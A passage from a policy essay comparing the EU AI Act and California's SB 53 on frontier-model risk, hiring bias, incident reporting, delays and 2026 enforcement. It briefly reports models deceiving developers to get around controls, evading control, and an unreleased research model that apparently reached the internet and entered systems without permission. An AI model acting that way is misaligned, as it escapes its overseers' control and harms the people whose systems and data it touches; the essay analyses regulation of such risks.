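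Companies that sign the Code promise to decide in advance how much of each risk they would accept, and to proceed only if a model stays within those limits. This resembles the priority rule for irreversible catastrophes that the AI4People framework lacked, except that each company proposes its own limits. Signing is voluntary. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, but both must still obey the Act.

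Even here, European law is only partly risk-first. "Systemic" is broader than "catastrophic", since a harm that affects a great many people slightly can be systemic. Developers following the Code must also consider other possible systemic risks, such as those to mental health, privacy and equal treatment.

### California's SB 53

SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is much narrower. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill, and it took effect in January 2026.

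The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading the control of its developer or user, or carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

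This threshold is far below human extinction. An accident that injured 51 people could qualify, so the law fits the wider idea of catastrophic risk better than Ord's existential risk. Its definition also doesn't depend on what the model understands or intends, so a legislator who accepted Floridi's account of agency without intelligence could vote for the law without contradiction.

| | AI Act, models with systemic risk | SB 53 |
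|---|---|---|
| Computing used in training | More than 10²⁵ operations | More than 10²⁶ operations |
| Size of company | Any | Most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue |
| Incident reports | Without undue delay; the Code allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation |
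| Power over a dangerous model | Regulators can restrict, withdraw or recall it | None |

The tenfold difference between the computing thresholds matters for older or cheaper models. GPT-4, at roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations, would be above the European threshold and below the Californian one. The fines differ even more. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a European fine of €600 million, while reaching a similar sum in California would take hundreds of separate violations.

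SB 53 works mainly by requiring companies to publish their plans and follow them. A large developer must explain how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, how it protects its models and whether it uses outside evaluators. When it releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessment results. It must also send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the risks from models it uses only internally. But the law sets no limit on risk, so a company that published a weak plan and followed it would generally comply.

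California bars AI companies from punishing staff who work on these risks for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or their own managers about a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The EU instead extends its general whistleblower law to breaches of the AI Act. California's rule covers dangers as well as breaches, which is valuable because an AI company could endanger people without breaking any law.

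### Two systems under both laws

Suppose a company sells software that shortlists 30% of men for interview but only 20% of equally qualified women. If 10,000 women apply to its clients, 1,000 of them lose an interview they should have had.

Under European law this is a high-risk system. Its developer would have to look for bias in the data, document how well the software works and let a person overrule it, and employers would have to tell applicants that they were using it. One would expect these duties from Floridi's principles of justice and explicability. California's SB 53 doesn't apply, because nobody is killed or injured, and even if the women lost more than $1 billion in wages, that would not be property damage from one of the law's three kinds of incident.

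California regulates biased hiring through its civil rights rules, which have expressly covered automated employment decisions since October 2025. The AI Act's duties for hiring software don't apply until December 2027, so for now European applicants depend on data protection law and older laws against discrimination.

A model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations that can break into well-defended corporate networks would fall under both the European and Californian laws, provided its developer is large enough for California's main duties. In Europe, the developer must assess and reduce the danger, and the Commission can keep the model off the market if it isn't satisfied. In California, the developer must publish its assessment and follow its own plan. Neither law forbids anyone to build such a model, unlike the superintelligence ban proposed in Congress.

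One of the models involved in the summer's incidents was an unreleased research model, which reveals a gap in both laws. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, but lawyers could argue about whether a test that reached the internet by mistake counts as real-world testing. The Code of Practice narrows the gap, since signatories promise to manage risks during development too.

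California's law covers models that a company uses only internally, but it defines reportable incidents narrowly. Most of the categories require death, injury or an actual catastrophe. The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A stolen database or a package of malicious code on 15 machines would probably not qualify, though regulators could learn from such near misses with the least harm. A better rule would require a report whenever a frontier model enters a system without permission, whatever the damage.

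### Help for beneficial uses

Several of the AI4People committee's 20 recommendations were about incentives for good uses of AI. The AI Act's main provision of this kind is the regulatory sandbox, where developers try out a system under a regulator's supervision. Companies that follow the regulator's guidance in good faith don't face fines under the Act for what they do in the sandbox. Under strict conditions, they may also reuse personal data to develop AI for certain public purposes, such as detecting disease or limiting climate change. This is the closest the Act comes to Floridi's idea of AI for social good.

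EU funding for AI comes from outside the AI Act. The Commission lists several programmes that accompany the Act, including AI Factories, which give start-ups and researchers access to supercomputers. California's SB 53 has a smaller counterpart in CalCompute, a plan for a public computing cluster. A consortium is due to report on the plan by January 2027, and the project depends on funding from the legislature.

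These measures make AI easier to develop, but most don't direct it towards any particular problem. A start-up can use a subsidised supercomputer to improve advertising as readily as to find new antibiotics. Nobody has a duty to use AI where it would help. A law designed to promote beneficence might require a public health service to explain why it hadn't adopted a tool supported by a good trial, such as the one tested on Swedish mammograms. Neither law does this, and in Europe that may be partly because the expert group dropped beneficence.

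Regulation can also cause underuse. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. If she is right, some useful medical and educational software will arrive late or not at all. A good system can be labelled high-risk, and checks can help it by giving buyers a reason to trust it. But a small company can't easily plan for checks whose details are missing.

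### Delays and enforcement in late 2026

The European Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to spell out by April 2025 what high-risk AI systems must do. They missed that deadline and a later one in August. By October 2026 they had published only one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's research service.

The EU therefore amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Member states now have until August 2027 to open their sandboxes, a year later than planned. Raposo calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks the EU has only given itself more time. The delays have set back both of the Act's aims for ordinary uses, which are to protect applicants from biased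 software and to help developers with useful software.

The rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine their developers. Its AI Office sent developers its first formal questions on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

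After the summer's incidents, a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said on 11 September that it was "high time" for developers to "get their house in order". He added that the Commission could, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had never before publicly mentioned a recall in connection with particular incidents. The Commission would not say which versions of the models were available in the EU, though their availability there could decide whether the Act applies to them. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) treated the affair as the law's first real test. In November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, which the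 Future of Life Institute publishes. So far the Commission appears to have relied on questions and warnings.

In 2019 the expert group put bias near the centre of its guidelines and mentioned superintelligence in a footnote. By the end of 2026 the EU was enforcing its rules on the most capable models but had postponed its rules on biased hiring. This looks like the outcome that Floridi's complaint about distraction would lead people to fear, but the order of events doesn't show that talk of catastrophe caused the delay. According to the Digital Omnibus, the hiring rules were delayed partly because the standards were late.

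The United States has no comparable federal law. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the administration now uses "Super Intelligence" as its name for all AI. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the auditors could start work a month before the standards they should be checking against are settled. Because the commitments are voluntary, a company that misses either deadline will not have broken the law.
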